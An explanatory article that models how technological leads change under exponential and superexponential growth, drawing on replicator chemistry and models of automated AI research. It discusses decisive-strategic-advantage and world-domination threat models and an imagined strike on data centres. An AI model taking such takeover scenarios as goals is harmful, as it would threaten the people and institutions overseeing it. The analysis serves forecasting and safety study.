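# Exponential and superexponential growth: whether technological leads widen or shrink

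## What a technological lead is and how to measure it

A technological lead is how far the leading actor in a technology is ahead of another. The actors may be countries, companies or research projects, and the technology may be anything that improves over time, from steam engines to artificial intelligence (AI). Followers usually advance too, so the same head start can stay constant, fade or become overwhelming, depending on how both sides grow.

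Much of the current interest in this question comes from AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that the first project to develop highly advanced AI might gain a decisive strategic advantage. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes his definition of this as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The worry is that AI may speed up the research that produces better AI, so that a small head start compounds. The economic record counts against this. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, describes a school of thought which holds that rivals invest, imitate and reallocate resources until early advantages wear away, and that only the speed of this process is in doubt. Sytsma's shorter essay of the same name gives Britain's lead in machinery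 and America's in semiconductors as examples.

Some writers accept the historical picture but still expect trouble. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) assumed that AI would bring something like the Industrial Revolution, only ten to a hundred times faster, with progress spread over many projects. He still put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more. The dispute is partly about facts, such as how quickly secrets leak, and partly about the word "ahead", which has several meanings that can give opposite answers.

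### Growth rates and kinds of growth

The growth rate, g, of a quantity is the quantity's increase per unit of time divided by its present size. If growth compounds continuously, the doubling time is ln 2 / g, or about 0.69 / g. According to Forethought, national economies have doubled roughly every 30 years in recent history, which corresponds to a growth rate of about 2.3% a year.

Growth is exponential when the growth rate g is constant, so every doubling takes the same time. Growth is slowing when g falls and superexponential when g keeps rising. In hyperbolic growth, an extreme form of superexponential growth, the doublings shorten so quickly that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. The table compares four paths, each with a first doubling that takes one year.

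| Kind of growth | Length of successive doublings (years) | Years to reach 4× | Years to reach 16× | Years to reach 1,024× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing (adds the same amount each year) | 1, 2, 4, 8 … | 3 | 15 | 1,023 |
| Exponential | 1, 1, 1, 1 … | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Superexponential, never infinite | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … | 1.5 | 2.08 | 2.93 |
| Hyperbolic | 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 … | 1.5 | 1.88 | 1.998 |

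The third path's doubling times, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, have no finite sum, so the path eventually passes every level but is finite at every date. The fourth path's doubling times, 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, add up to 2, so it would double infinitely many times before the end of the second year. Forethought writes hyperbolic growth as Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting level and k is a constant. Under this formula, the growth rate is kY, proportional to the level already reached, and the denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(kY₀). Setting Y₀ = 1 and k = 1/2 gives the bottom row. No physical quantity becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic formula can only describe a stretch of history that ends before the denominator reaches zero.

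These distinctions are easy to see on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step upward multiplies the quantity by the same factor. Exponential growth appears as a straight line whose steepness is the growth rate. War on the Rocks gives the example of Moore's law, the pattern of computer chip performance doubling about every two years. The curve bends below the straight line when growth slows and above it when growth is superexponential.

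### Three measures of a lead

Suppose a leader has reached level L and a follower level F. The gap between them has at least three reasonable measures:

- The absolute difference, L − F, in whatever units the technology or output comes in.
- The lead ratio, L / F.
- The time lag, meaning how long the follower takes to reach the level the leader has now.

In *A New Measure of Disparities in Development* (1987), the economist Pavle Sicherl described the first two measures as vertical comparisons between two growth curves, made at a single date, and the time lag as a horizontal comparison, made at a single level. In one of his examples, men's wages in 1976 were 37% above women's. Men's wages had already reached the women's 1976 level in 1969, so the time lag was seven years.

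That seven-year figure measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The time lag in the list above is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level, so it depends on future growth. Sicherl showed that if the follower grows exponentially at rate g, this forward lag is ln(L/F) / g. Faster growth by the follower therefore shortens the lag even if the ratio stays the same. With a ratio of 2, the lag is about 35 years if the follower grows at 2% a year, and one year if it doubles annually.

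The measures can therefore give different answers for the same pair. If a leader at 200 and a follower at 100 both double every ten years, they will be at 400 and 200 after a decade. The absolute difference will have doubled, but the ratio will still be 2 and the lag still ten years. If both then start doubling every year, the ratio stays at 2, the lag falls to one year and the difference grows much faster. Depending on the measure chosen, someone could argue that the lead is growing, steady or shrinking.

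When growth rates differ, the lead in years also depends on how it is measured. Suppose the leader starts at twice the follower's level and grows at 3% a year, while the follower grows at 5%. The follower is about 23 years behind, counting back to when the leader was at the follower's present level, and will reach the leader's present level in about 14 years. Because the leader will have grown in the meantime, drawing level takes ln 2 / (0.05 − 0.03), or nearly 35 years. Sicherl distinguished this time to full equality from the time lag. Forecasts that a rival will "catch up in n years" are often unclear about which of the two is meant.

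The measured size of a lead depends on what is counted as well as on the formula. In *technologies and their diffusion* (2018), Diego Comin and Marti Mestieri traced 25 technologies through 139 countries over two centuries. They found that the delay before a new technology arrives has converged across countries, while the intensity with which countries use it has diverged. Arrival dates alone would suggest that poor countries were catching up, but the amount of use suggests that they were falling behind. Comin and Mestieri used both measures to explain long-run differences in income growth.

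### A follower who retraces the leader's path

One case is simple enough to settle exactly. Let A(t) be the leader's level at time t, always rising, and let the follower pass through the same levels in the same order but τ later, so that the follower's level is A(t − τ). To find the time lag at any moment, look for the delay d after which the follower reaches the leader's present level:

A(t + d − τ) = A(t)

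Since A never takes the same value twice, the two times inside the brackets must be equal, so d = τ and the time lag is constant. The argument doesn't otherwise depend on the shape of A, so the result holds for slowing, exponential and hyperbolic growth.

The lead ratio, A(t) / A(t − τ), is the factor by which the leader has grown over the last τ, so it depends on the shape of the growth curve. The logarithm of the ratio changes at the rate g(t) − g(t − τ), where g(t) is the leader's growth rate now and g(t − τ) is its growth rate one lag ago, which is also the follower's growth rate now. Under exponential growth, the two rates are equal and the ratio is constant. If the growth rate is falling, the ratio shrinks, toward 1 if the growth rate falls to zero and toward a constant above 1 if it settles at a positive value. If growth is superexponential, the ratio rises, without limit in the hyperbolic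 case.

The same six-month lag produces different ratios between the leader's level and the follower's, depending on how fast the technology grows. If the technology doubles once a year, the leader grows by half a doubling in six months, so the ratio is the square root of 2, about 1.41. If it doubles every six months, the ratio is 2. If it doubles every month, six doublings fit into the lag and the ratio is 64.

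When growth speeds up, the ratio between leader and follower rises for the length of the lag and then levels off. If the leader has been doubling yearly and switches to doubling monthly, and the follower makes the same switch six months later, the ratio starts at 1.41. Three months after the leader's switch it is about 9.5, because the leader has doubled three times while the follower is still growing at the old pace. At six months it reaches 64, the follower speeds up too, and the ratio stops rising. If the leader later goes back to doubling yearly, the ratio returns to 1.41 over the next six months. So acceleration enlarges a lead even if the follower makes no mistakes and has no bad luck, but the lead keeps growing only if the acceleration continues.

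Kokotajlo's argument uses the same arithmetic. With exponential growth, the logarithm of the ratio between leader and follower is g × τ, the growth rate times the lag, so when growth is ten times faster, a lag one tenth as long produces the same ratio. A 3-year lead in a world moving ten times faster than the Industrial Revolution, or a 0.3-year lead in one moving a hundred times faster, would equal a 30-year lead in the industrial era. Kokotajlo thought that 30 years would have been enough for a great power to conquer the rest, noting that the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, once iron-hulled steamships had arrived.

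Real followers may not retrace the leader's path, because they may copy, skip steps or run short of computing hardware. Later sections cover these cases. But when two actors each grow from their own level under the same law, the follower does retrace the leader's path after a constant lag, which makes that lag a natural baseline.

### Which measure matters for which purpose

For market share, the ratio is the right measure. If two firms sell in proportion to their technological level, the leader's share is R / (1 + R), where R is the lead ratio. The ratios of 1.41, 2 and 64 then give shares of 59%, 67% and 98%. Shares of world output work similarly, except that the comparison is with everyone else combined, whose output can be vastly larger than a small project's. In the online discussion of Bostrom's chapter in KatjaGrace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano noted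 that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still have a modest fraction of world output after a 10,000-fold rise in productivity, and would be smaller than the world's militaries after a 1,000-fold rise. Another participant objected that a project need not outproduce the world to dominate it, since superiority over a well-chosen part, such as the armed forces of the northern hemisphere, might be enough. Christiano's figures are much more directly relevant to economic dominance than to conquest.

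Military strength is harder to measure, because it is unclear whether the ratio of the two sides' resources or the difference between them decides wars. The economist Jack Hirshleifer's 1989 paper *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* compares a formula of each kind for the chance that side 1 wins when the sides commit resources C₁ and C₂. In the ratio formula, side 1's odds of victory are (C₁/C₂)^m, where m measures how strongly a resource advantage affects the odds. A 64-fold advantage gives a 98% chance of winning if m is 1 but only 89% if m is 0.5. As m grows without limit, the formula approaches Frederick Lanchester's combat equations, in which the larger force always wins, however slight its advantage.

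In Hirshleifer's alternative, side 1's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + exp[k(C₂ − C₁)]), which depends only on the difference between the two sides' forces, C₁ and C₂. When k is 0.04, forces of 100 against 50 give the stronger side an 88% chance. Doubling both, to 200 against 100, raises the chance to 98%, although the ratio has not changed. If both sides grow exponentially at the same rate, the leader's chance of winning therefore rises every year under this formula but stays constant under the ratio formula. Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to suit idealised battles with full information and no place to hide, and the difference form to suit conflicts with refuges, poor information and victors who tire. Both formulas as written assume that a unit of resources is equally effective on either side. A technological lead violates that assumption, so using either formula would require an estimate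 of how much more effective each unit of the leader's forces is.

Calendar time is the measure that matters for how long others have to respond, because legislatures and treaty negotiations do not speed up when a technology does. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers could compress decades of development into years or months, and that the resulting problems would arrive faster than existing institutions can handle. The time lag is only a rough guide to how long others have. In the example above, where the leader moves from yearly to monthly doubling, the ratio passes 4 in less than two months, long before the six-month lag ends. A follower who expects this has reason to act early. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* imagines the United States on track to reach superintelligence three months before China, and China considering strikes on American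 data centres to prevent it.

Most published comparisons of AI systems measure benchmark scores or algorithmic efficiency (how little computing a given capability requires), rather than any of these things directly. Ratios of benchmark scores are close to meaningless. If one system answers 90% of questions correctly and another 99%, the ratio of their scores is 1.1 and the ratio of their error rates is 10. Ratios of chess ratings are no better, because the zero point is arbitrary. A 400-point advantage means winning about 90% of the time whether the players are rated around 1,500 or 2,800. The time lag avoids this problem because the follower matches the leader's earlier score and earlier error rate on the same day. Sicherl recommended it partly because it can be compared across very different indicators.

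Efficiency can be meaningfully compared as a ratio, but a developer with twice the efficiency need not have twice the power. It can run twice as many copies of a system on the same hardware, but turning their work into goods or weapons also takes factories, materials and testing, which efficiency does not double. If power rose only with the square root of efficiency, a 64-fold lead in efficiency would give an eightfold lead in power; with an exponent of 0.1, the lead in power would be about 1.5-fold. Sytsma therefore models the gaps in technology, deployment and hardware as separate quantities that affect one another. *Decisive Economic Advantage* points out that when the Chinese company DeepSeek appeared to match American models in January 2025 through greater efficiency, this did not by itself narrow the gaps in deployment and infrastructure. Sytsma's results are about income, and he warns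 against reading them as estimates of military or geopolitical power.

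## How each growth law changes the lead between two separate actors

Suppose that two actors share nothing. Neither copies, trades with or hires from the other, so each one's progress depends only on the level it has already reached. Real rivals are rarely this isolated, but the case shows what a growth law does to a lead on its own. In the simplest useful family of growth laws, the level A changes according to

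dA/dt = kA^(1+ε)

Here k is a constant that measures how productive the actor is, and ε is the acceleration exponent. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, g = kA^ε, so a 1% rise in the level raises the growth rate by about ε percent. If ε is 0.5, quadrupling the level doubles the growth rate. If ε is zero, the growth rate stays at k.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes this power law as a common starting point for models of AI that helps improve AI, though it uses a single exponent in place of 1+ε. Economists had long used the law to let returns rise or fall with the level of technology. For AI research, ε depends mainly on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

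### Solving the equation

The equation becomes easy once one follows A^(−ε) instead of A. By the chain rule,

d(A^(−ε))/dt = −εA^(−ε−1) × dA/dt = −εk

The right-hand side is a constant, so A^(−ε) moves in a straight line over time, however steeply A itself may curve. If the actor starts at level A₀ with growth rate g, the solution is

A(t) = A₀(1 − εgt)^(−1/ε)

As ε approaches zero, this becomes ordinary exponential growth, A₀e^(gt). When ε is negative, the level rises only as a power of time. An actor with ε = −1 adds the same amount every year, and one with ε = −0.5 grows roughly with the square of time.

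When ε is positive, the bracket shrinks and reaches zero at

t = 1/(εg)

This is the blow-up date, at which the formula gives an infinite level. An actor that starts out growing at 50% a year, continuously compounded, would reach it in two years if ε is 1, in four years if ε is 0.5 and in ten years if ε is 0.2. Each doubling takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before, which is half as long at ε = 1, 71% as long at ε = 0.5 and 87% as long at ε = 0.2. With ε = 0.001 the blow-up date would be 2,000 years away, and for most of that time nobody could tell the path from an exponential. A positive ε therefore implies acceleration, but how soon the acceleration becomes dramatic depends largely on the size of ε.

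Superexponential growth that never becomes infinite comes from equations outside this power-law family, as Ord shows.

### A difference that never changes

Now let a leader at level L and a follower at level F obey the same equation, with the same k and the same ε. Both L^(−ε) and F^(−ε) change at the rate −εk. Since they change at the same rate, the difference between them is constant:

F^(−ε) − L^(−ε) = D

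D is the constant time lag from the previous section, expressed in different units. If the follower is τ behind the leader on the same path, D equals εkτ. When ε is positive, the follower's blow-up date also comes τ after the leader's. This equation determines how the lead ratio changes.

With negative ε, the exponent −ε is positive, and the two quantities with a fixed difference both grow without limit. The difference shrinks relative to them, so the ratio of leader to follower falls towards 1. If ε = −0.5 and the leader starts at 400 and the follower at 100, their square roots start at 20 and 10 and stay 10 apart. When the follower reaches 10,000, its square root is 100, so the leader's is 110 and the leader is at 12,100. The ratio has fallen from 4 to 1.21, although the absolute gap has widened from 300 to 2,100.

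When ε is zero, the same argument applies to logarithms. The difference between ln L and ln F is constant, so the ratio of L to F is constant too. In Forethought's example, the American economy stays eight times the size of Britain's.

When ε is positive, L^(−ε) and F^(−ε) both fall towards zero, and the difference between them, D, stays constant. L^(−ε) reaches zero first. As it does, the leader's level grows without limit while F^(−ε) approaches D and the follower's level stays finite, so the ratio also grows without limit. For example, if ε is 1 and the leader starts at 2 and the follower at 1, their reciprocals start at 0.5 and 1. By the time the follower has grown to 1.8, its reciprocal is 0.556 and the leader's is 0.056, which puts the leader at 18 and raises the ratio from 2 to 10.

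The table applies this to a follower that starts 10% behind, in the sense that the lead ratio is 1.1.

| ε | Level at time t, as a multiple of the starting level | Blow-up date if g starts at 50% a year | Lead ratio once the follower has grown tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 + gt | none | 1.01 |
| −0.5 | (1 + gt/2)² | none | 1.03 |
| 0 | e^(gt) | none | 1.10 |
| 0.2 | (1 − gt/5)^(−5) | 10 years | 1.16 |
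| 0.5 | (1 − gt/2)^(−2) | 4 years | 1.37 |
| 1 | 1 / (1 − gt) | 2 years | 11 |

Except in the bottom row, the values in the last column differ far less than one would expect from the terms "exponential" and "superexponential". After tenfold growth with ε at 0.2, a 10% lead becomes a 16% lead.

### Exponential growth at unequal rates

Exponential growth preserves the ratio between leader and follower only if both grow at the same rate. If the leader grows at 50% a year and the follower at 40%, the ratio rises by a factor of 1.5/1.4, or about 7%, each year. It doubles in about ten years, during which the leader grows 59-fold and the follower 29-fold. The ratio rises without limit even though both growth rates stay constant.

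A widening ratio is weak evidence of superexponential growth, because the leader may just have a faster exponential rate thanks to a lasting advantage in researchers, money or management. Telling the two apart requires checking whether each actor's own growth rate rises with its level. The distinction matters for forecasts because a follower can close a gap in exponential rates by hiring or investing more, whereas under superexponential growth (positive ε) the leader grows faster because it is ahead.

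### How much growth it takes to widen a small lead

The conserved difference also shows how far both actors must travel before a lead becomes large. Write R for the lead ratio L/F. Dividing the conserved difference by F^(−ε) gives

1 − R^(−ε) = D × F^ε

Since D is fixed, the left-hand side must grow in step with F^ε. Comparing a starting ratio R₀ with a later ratio R, the follower's own growth in the meantime is

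growth of follower = [(1 − R^(−ε)) / (1 − R₀^(−ε))]^(1/ε)

The factor by which the follower must grow depends only on ε and the starting and final ratios, not on the productivity k or calendar time. Starting from a 10% lead, the follower must grow by the following factors before the ratio reaches each level.

| ε | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 10 | Ratio of 100 | Leader's blow-up date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
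| 1 | 5.5 | 9.9 | 10.9 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 216 | 374 | 462 |
| 0.2 | 15,000 | 2.9 million | 33 million | 417 million |

At ε = 0.1, the follower must grow by a factor of about 23 trillion before the ratio between leader and follower reaches 10. In each case, the leader's growth factor is about nine times the follower's, because the ratio rises from 1.1 to 10.

The numbers become so large because a small lead makes the leader grow only slightly faster than the follower. Under the power law, the leader's growth rate is R^ε times the follower's. With a 10% lead and ε = 1, the leader grows 10% faster, for example at 55% a year against 50%. With ε = 0.5 the advantage is 4.9%, and with ε = 0.2 it is 1.9%, or 51% a year against 50%. This advantage increases only as the lead grows, which happens slowly at first. By the time the ratio is 10, a leader with ε = 0.2 is growing 58% faster than its follower,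 and a leader with ε = 1 is growing ten times as fast.

For the same amount of technological growth, a lasting difference in growth rates widens a lead more than mild acceleration does. If two actors grow exponentially at 50% and 40% a year, a 10% lead becomes a tenfold one after the follower has grown about 47,000-fold. Equally productive actors with accelerating growth at ε = 0.2 need 2.9 million-fold growth for the same change, though they may reach it sooner.

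Calendar time gives a different impression. Suppose the leader starts at 50% a year, again continuously compounded. A 10% lead is then a time lag of about ten weeks at each of the three values of ε in the table. The share of the time to the leader's blow-up date that is still left when the ratio reaches R is

(R₀^ε − 1) / (R^ε − 1)

The leader's level reaches ten times the follower's after 1.98 years at ε = 1, 3.91 years at ε = 0.5 and 9.67 years at ε = 0.2. When it does, about eight days, one month and four months respectively remain before the leader's level would become infinite, or 1.1%, 2.3% and 3.3% of the total time to that date. Halfway to that date, the leader's level is only about 1.2 times the follower's in all three cases.

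The formula does eventually turn a ten-week lag into an overwhelming ratio, but almost entirely at the end, when the formula is most likely to have stopped applying. At ε = 0.2, someone who expects a tenfold lead must believe that the technology can improve by a factor of millions without reaching a ceiling, and that the law will hold throughout. At ε = 1, the leader's technology only has to improve by a factor of 90. Ord remarks that AI which speeds up its own improvement would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, and so make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. The gap does widen for any positive ε, but how much it widens depends very heavily on the value of ε.

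Under superexponential growth, a large lead widens after much less growth than a small one. Forethought's charts of superexponential growth use the equation with ε = 1. At that value, a starting ratio of 8, like that between the American and British economies, becomes 100 after the smaller economy has grown by only 13%. The smaller economy would have to grow by 94% at ε = 0.5, and 17-fold at ε = 0.2. For a 1% lead to become tenfold, the follower must grow 91-fold at ε = 1 and about 19,000-fold at ε = 0.5. A claim that superexponential growth lets the leader pull far ahead is therefore hard to assess without knowing both ε and the initial ratio.

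### When one actor is more productive

The difference between the two actors' values of A^(−ε) stays constant only if they have the same k. If one actor is more productive, each value still changes linearly over time, but the two rates differ.

Under slowing growth, the ratio between the two actors' levels tends to (k₁/k₂)^(1/|ε|), where k₁ and k₂ are their productivities. This limit doesn't depend on the starting levels, and it equals 1 only if the productivities are equal. With ε = −0.5, an actor that is 10% more productive ends up 21% ahead, whether it began in front or behind. With ε = −0.1, which is close to exponential growth, the same 10% advantage leads to a ratio of 2.6.

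Under superexponential growth, the actor with the higher growth rate today wins, because it will keep growing faster than its rival and so has the earlier blow-up date, 1/(εg), where g is the current growth rate. A follower will eventually overtake if its productivity exceeds the leader's by more than a factor of R₀^ε, where R₀ is the initial lead expressed as a ratio. To overcome a 10% lead, its productivity must be more than 10% higher than the leader's at ε = 1, but only 4.9% higher at ε = 0.5 and 1.9% higher at ε = 0.2. For a twofold lead, the thresholds are 100%, 41% and 15%.

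Small leads are therefore fragile under mild acceleration. At ε = 0.2, the leader has a very long way to go before its 10% advantage matters much. It also has almost no protection against a slightly better-run competitor, and if one overtook it, the ratio would widen in the competitor's favor. A large lead under strong acceleration is much safer, since a follower would need to be several times as productive as the leader to overcome it.

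### The same three outcomes in self-copying molecules

Chemists who study the origin of life arrived at this classification by asking what happens when several kinds of molecule copy themselves side by side, and whether natural selection could begin among them. Karev and Koonin (2013), in *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain*, analyse a model by Eörs Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith in which the amount x of each kind of molecule grows as dx/dt = kx^q, which is the equation above with q in place of 1+ε. The outcome is "survival of everybody" for q below 1, survival of the fittest for q equal to 1, and "survival of the common" for q above 1.

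Molecules in a vessel are not separate actors, because they share space and raw materials. Schuster and Stadler (2007), in *Early Replicons*, explain why they can still be compared with separate actors. If the outflow from the vessel removes the same fraction of every kind of molecule, and all kinds follow growth laws of the same power, then their relative amounts pass through the same values as in free growth, but over a stretched timescale. On that timescale, hyperbolic growth does not become infinite in finite time, and the winner's share only approaches 100%.

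**Coexistence.** In 1986 Günter von Kiedrowski made a six-unit strand of nucleic acid that copied itself by lining up two three-unit pieces and joining them. The new strand tends to stick to the old one, and a stuck pair cannot copy. Pairs form at a rate proportional to the square of the number of free strands and separate at a rate proportional to the number of pairs. When strands are plentiful, nearly all are in pairs, so the number of free strands grows only with the square root of the total. Quadrupling the total therefore only doubles the rate at which new copies form, which corresponds to ε = −0.5.

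Szilágyi, Zachar and colleagues (2017), in *Ecology and Evolution in the RNA World*, report an exponent q close to 1/2 in almost all the artificial systems of this kind that chemists have examined. If two such molecules copy at rates r₁ and r₂, the ratio of their amounts tends to r₁²/r₂², so if one copies twice as fast as the other, the ratio levels off at four. This is the limit derived above for unequal productivities, with ε = −0.5.

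The guarantee that every kind of molecule survives comes partly from a flaw in the formula. When ε is negative, the growth rate kx^ε becomes infinite as x approaches zero, so a kind that is nearly extinct always recovers. Schuster and Stadler criticised an early model by Szathmáry and Irina Gladkih for this reason. In reality, rare strands seldom meet a partner to stick to, so they grow exponentially at a finite rate. Kovács, Barabás and colleagues (2026), in *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators*, modelled the pairing explicitly and found definite limits on how many kinds can coexist. A newcomer cannot establish itself if its maximum growth rate is too low. Random losses can also eliminate rare kinds, but *Stochastic parabolic growth promotes coexistence and a relaxed error threshold* finds that nearly all survive when populations are large and copying rates are similar.

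The same flaw applies to technology. A negative ε estimated from actors near the frontier would imply, if taken literally, that a follower starting from almost nothing grows almost infinitely fast. Slowing growth helps followers close the ratio between the leader's level and their own, but only over the range of levels where there is reason to think the law applies.

**Exponential growth.** Exponential growth has the opposite effect, because any lasting difference in copying rate compounds. In the late 1960s Sol Spiegelman's group put RNA from a virus called Qβ into a solution with the enzyme that copies it, and repeatedly moved a small sample into fresh solution. The virus's full working sequence started with an overwhelming lead, as the only one in the vessel. Szilágyi and colleagues recount that it had disappeared by the fourth transfer, and that the population eventually consisted of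 strands about a fifth as long that copied 15 times faster.

**Survival of the first established.** In *Emergence of the Hypercycle*, Eigen and Schuster (1979) begin by asking why there are millions of species of plants and animals but only one universal genetic code. The hypercycle, which Eigen proposed in 1971 and developed with Schuster, is a ring of self-copying molecules in which each kind helps the next to copy, and the last helps the first. Copying requires two members of the ring to meet, so the ring grows at a rate proportional to the square of its concentration, which is hyperbolic growth with ε = 1.

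*Hypercycle* (Szostak, Wasik and Blazewicz, 2016) describes the result as selection that happens once and for ever. When several rings start from similar concentrations, the one with the highest growth constant wins. Once it dominates, even a much more efficient ring can hardly replace it. *Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Approach to the Population Dynamics of Early Replicators* gives the exact threshold for two kinds with efficiencies a and b. The first kind wins only if its initial share is above b/(a + b). A newcomer ten times as efficient as the incumbent must therefore start with more than one eleventh of the total, about 9%, but a new mutant starts as a single molecule. The same threshold applies to a follower at ε = 1, who has to be ten times as productive to overcome a tenfold lead.

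On this account, the genetic code is universal because it was established first, whether or not it was the best one possible. The case for permanent lock-in by the first to arrive is mostly mathematical, and laboratory evidence supports coexistence and the survival of the faster much better. Szostak and colleagues knew of no experimental demonstration of a hypercycle as of 2016. The closest result, published in 2012, was a cooperating network of RNA fragments that lacked the required structure. Szilágyi and colleagues recommend abandoning the hypercycle as a theory of life's origin, mainly because molecules that benefit from the cycle without contributing to it can destroy it. Hyperbolic growth does occur elsewhere in biology, as Schuster and Stadler note for the early phase of a virus infecting a bacterium.

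The experiments also show one system moving from one growth law to another. Schuster and Stadler describe Qβ RNA growing exponentially (ε = 0) while there is enzyme to spare, then by a constant amount per hour (ε = −1) once every enzyme molecule is occupied, and finally hardly at all. The ratio between two actors on such a path would stay constant during the first stage and shrink during the second, even if their skill and effort stayed the same. We could not infer ε at the next stage of a technology from an estimate at the current one.

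Rivals may also follow different growth laws. Kovács and colleagues added one exponentially growing kind of molecule to a community whose other members slow their own copying by pairing. Any increase in the total concentration then went entirely to the exponential kind, even when it copied more slowly than the others, and the amounts of the others stayed the same. In a fluctuating environment, the others could eventually die out by chance. Between two separate actors, a follower whose level grows exponentially eventually overtakes a leader whose level rises as a fixed power of time, whatever the initial ratio.

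## Which growth law automated AI research would follow

Whether a lead in AI widens or shrinks between separate actors depends largely on ε, the acceleration exponent. Most attempts to derive ε for AI research start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe the growth of whole economies:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, which for AI usually means algorithmic efficiency. L now stands for the amount of research labour, and δ for the productivity of each researcher. The growth rate is then

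g = δL^λ A^(−β)

The duplication parameter, λ, measures how much progress increases when more people work at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.6, they make only 52% more, because some of them repeat each other's work or get in each other's way.

The idea-difficulty parameter, β, describes how quickly improvements become harder to find. If β is 0.4, the same researchers produce 24% less proportional growth after each doubling of the technology. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) gives Moore's law as an example. The density of transistors on a chip grew at a steady 35% a year for decades after 1971, but by the end of that period each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. If improvements had stayed equally easy to find, that extra effort would have raised the growth rate 18-fold. Jones puts β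 for chips at about 0.2.

With a fixed research staff, the equation is the power law of the previous section with ε = −β, so growth always slows. Steady progress requires research effort to keep rising. The returns to research, r = λ/β, are the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Most of the examples below use λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, round numbers chosen for illustration, which give r = 1.5.

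### When people do the research

Suppose human researchers do all the work and their number grows at a steady rate n. By the chain rule, A^β rises by βδL^λ per unit of time. Since L^λ grows exponentially at rate λn, A^β eventually grows at that rate too, and A grows at λn/β, or r × n. If the number of researchers grows at 50% a year, continuously compounded, and r is 1.5, efficiency eventually grows at 75% a year. Jones derives the same formula for whole economies, where population growth sets n.

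Growth is then exponential, but it does not preserve leads. Take two actors whose staffs both grow at rate n. Each actor's A^β is the sum of a term proportional to L^λ, which grows exponentially, and a constant that reflects where the actor started. The constants matter less and less, so the ratio between the two levels tends to

A₁/A₂ → (L₁/L₂)^r

If r is 1.5, an actor with twice the research staff of its rival ends up 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as far advanced. Its lead approaches this ratio whether it starts out larger or smaller. If the staffs are equal, any lead eventually disappears.

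Any excess over the settled ratio decays at rate λn, which is 30% a year in this example. If the staffs are equal and the follower is already growing at its long-run rate, a twofold lead falls to 1.45 after 2.3 years, 1.21 after 4.6 years and 1.04 after ten.

This differs from the exponential growth in the previous section, where ε was zero, each actor's progress came from its own level of technology, and the ratio stayed constant. Progress here comes from a growing staff, and a higher level of technology slows it, because the leader has already made the easier discoveries. With the same staff, a leader at twice the follower's level grows only 76% as fast. In both cases the leader's progress is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so a steady exponential trend in AI is not evidence that leads in AI last.

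A lasting advantage in staff produces a lasting lead. If both staffs grow at rate n, the lead settles at ln(L₁/L₂)/n years, the time the follower needs to build its staff up to the leader's present size. With twice the staff and growth of 50% a year, the leader ends up about 1.4 years ahead, whatever the value of r. If the leader's staff also grows faster than the follower's, the ratio between their technologies rises without limit, at r times the difference between the two staff growth rates.

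Jones warns against applying the equation to single countries, because ideas cross borders. Luxembourg and Singapore, for example, also grow through discoveries made elsewhere. The results here apply to rivals who learn nothing from each other, and any exchange of ideas would help the one behind.

### When AI does the research

Now suppose that AI does all the research, running on a fixed amount of compute, C. If efficiency doubles, the same hardware can run twice as many automated researchers, so the amount of research labour is L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

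dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

This is the power law again, with ε = λ − β. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the automated workforce, which multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ, while the greater difficulty of the remaining ideas divides it by 2^β. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r is larger than 1. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) made this the main test of whether AI progress could accelerate through better software alone. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the same test and cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research.

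The value of r settles whether growth accelerates, but how strongly it accelerates also depends on λ. Since β = λ/r, the exponent can be written as

ε = λ(1 − 1/r)

| Returns to research, r | ε if λ = 0.3 | ε if λ = 0.6 | ε if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.08 | −0.15 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| No diminishing returns (β = 0) | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1 |

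Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, so ε can reach 1 only if researchers never duplicate each other's work and improvements never become harder to find. Under this model, ε for automated AI research would be well below the value of 1 used in Forethought's charts. If ε is 0.2, a twofold lead grows to tenfold only after the follower has improved about 190-fold and the leader about 940-fold.

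Automation can still turn a shrinking lead into a widening one. Suppose the leader's technology is at twice the follower's level, and the two have equal staffs and equal compute. While people do the research, the leader grows 24% more slowly than the follower. Once AI does it, the leader's better software also gives it twice as many researchers, and it grows 15% faster. The research is as difficult as before, but the leader's technology now determines how many researchers it has as well as how hard the next discovery is.

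If r is below 1, automation doesn't reverse the contest, but it makes compute far more important. The ratio between two fully automated actors then tends to

A₁/A₂ → (C₁/C₂)^(r/(1−r))

With r at 0.8, an actor with twice the compute of another eventually becomes 16 times as advanced. Under human research, twice the staff would have made it only 1.7 times as advanced. But the lead takes a very long time to reach 16. If the two actors start level and λ is 0.4, the one with more compute is only 4.4 times as advanced by the time the other has improved a thousandfold. Over any realistic stretch of progress, values of r slightly below 1 and slightly above 1 would look much the same.

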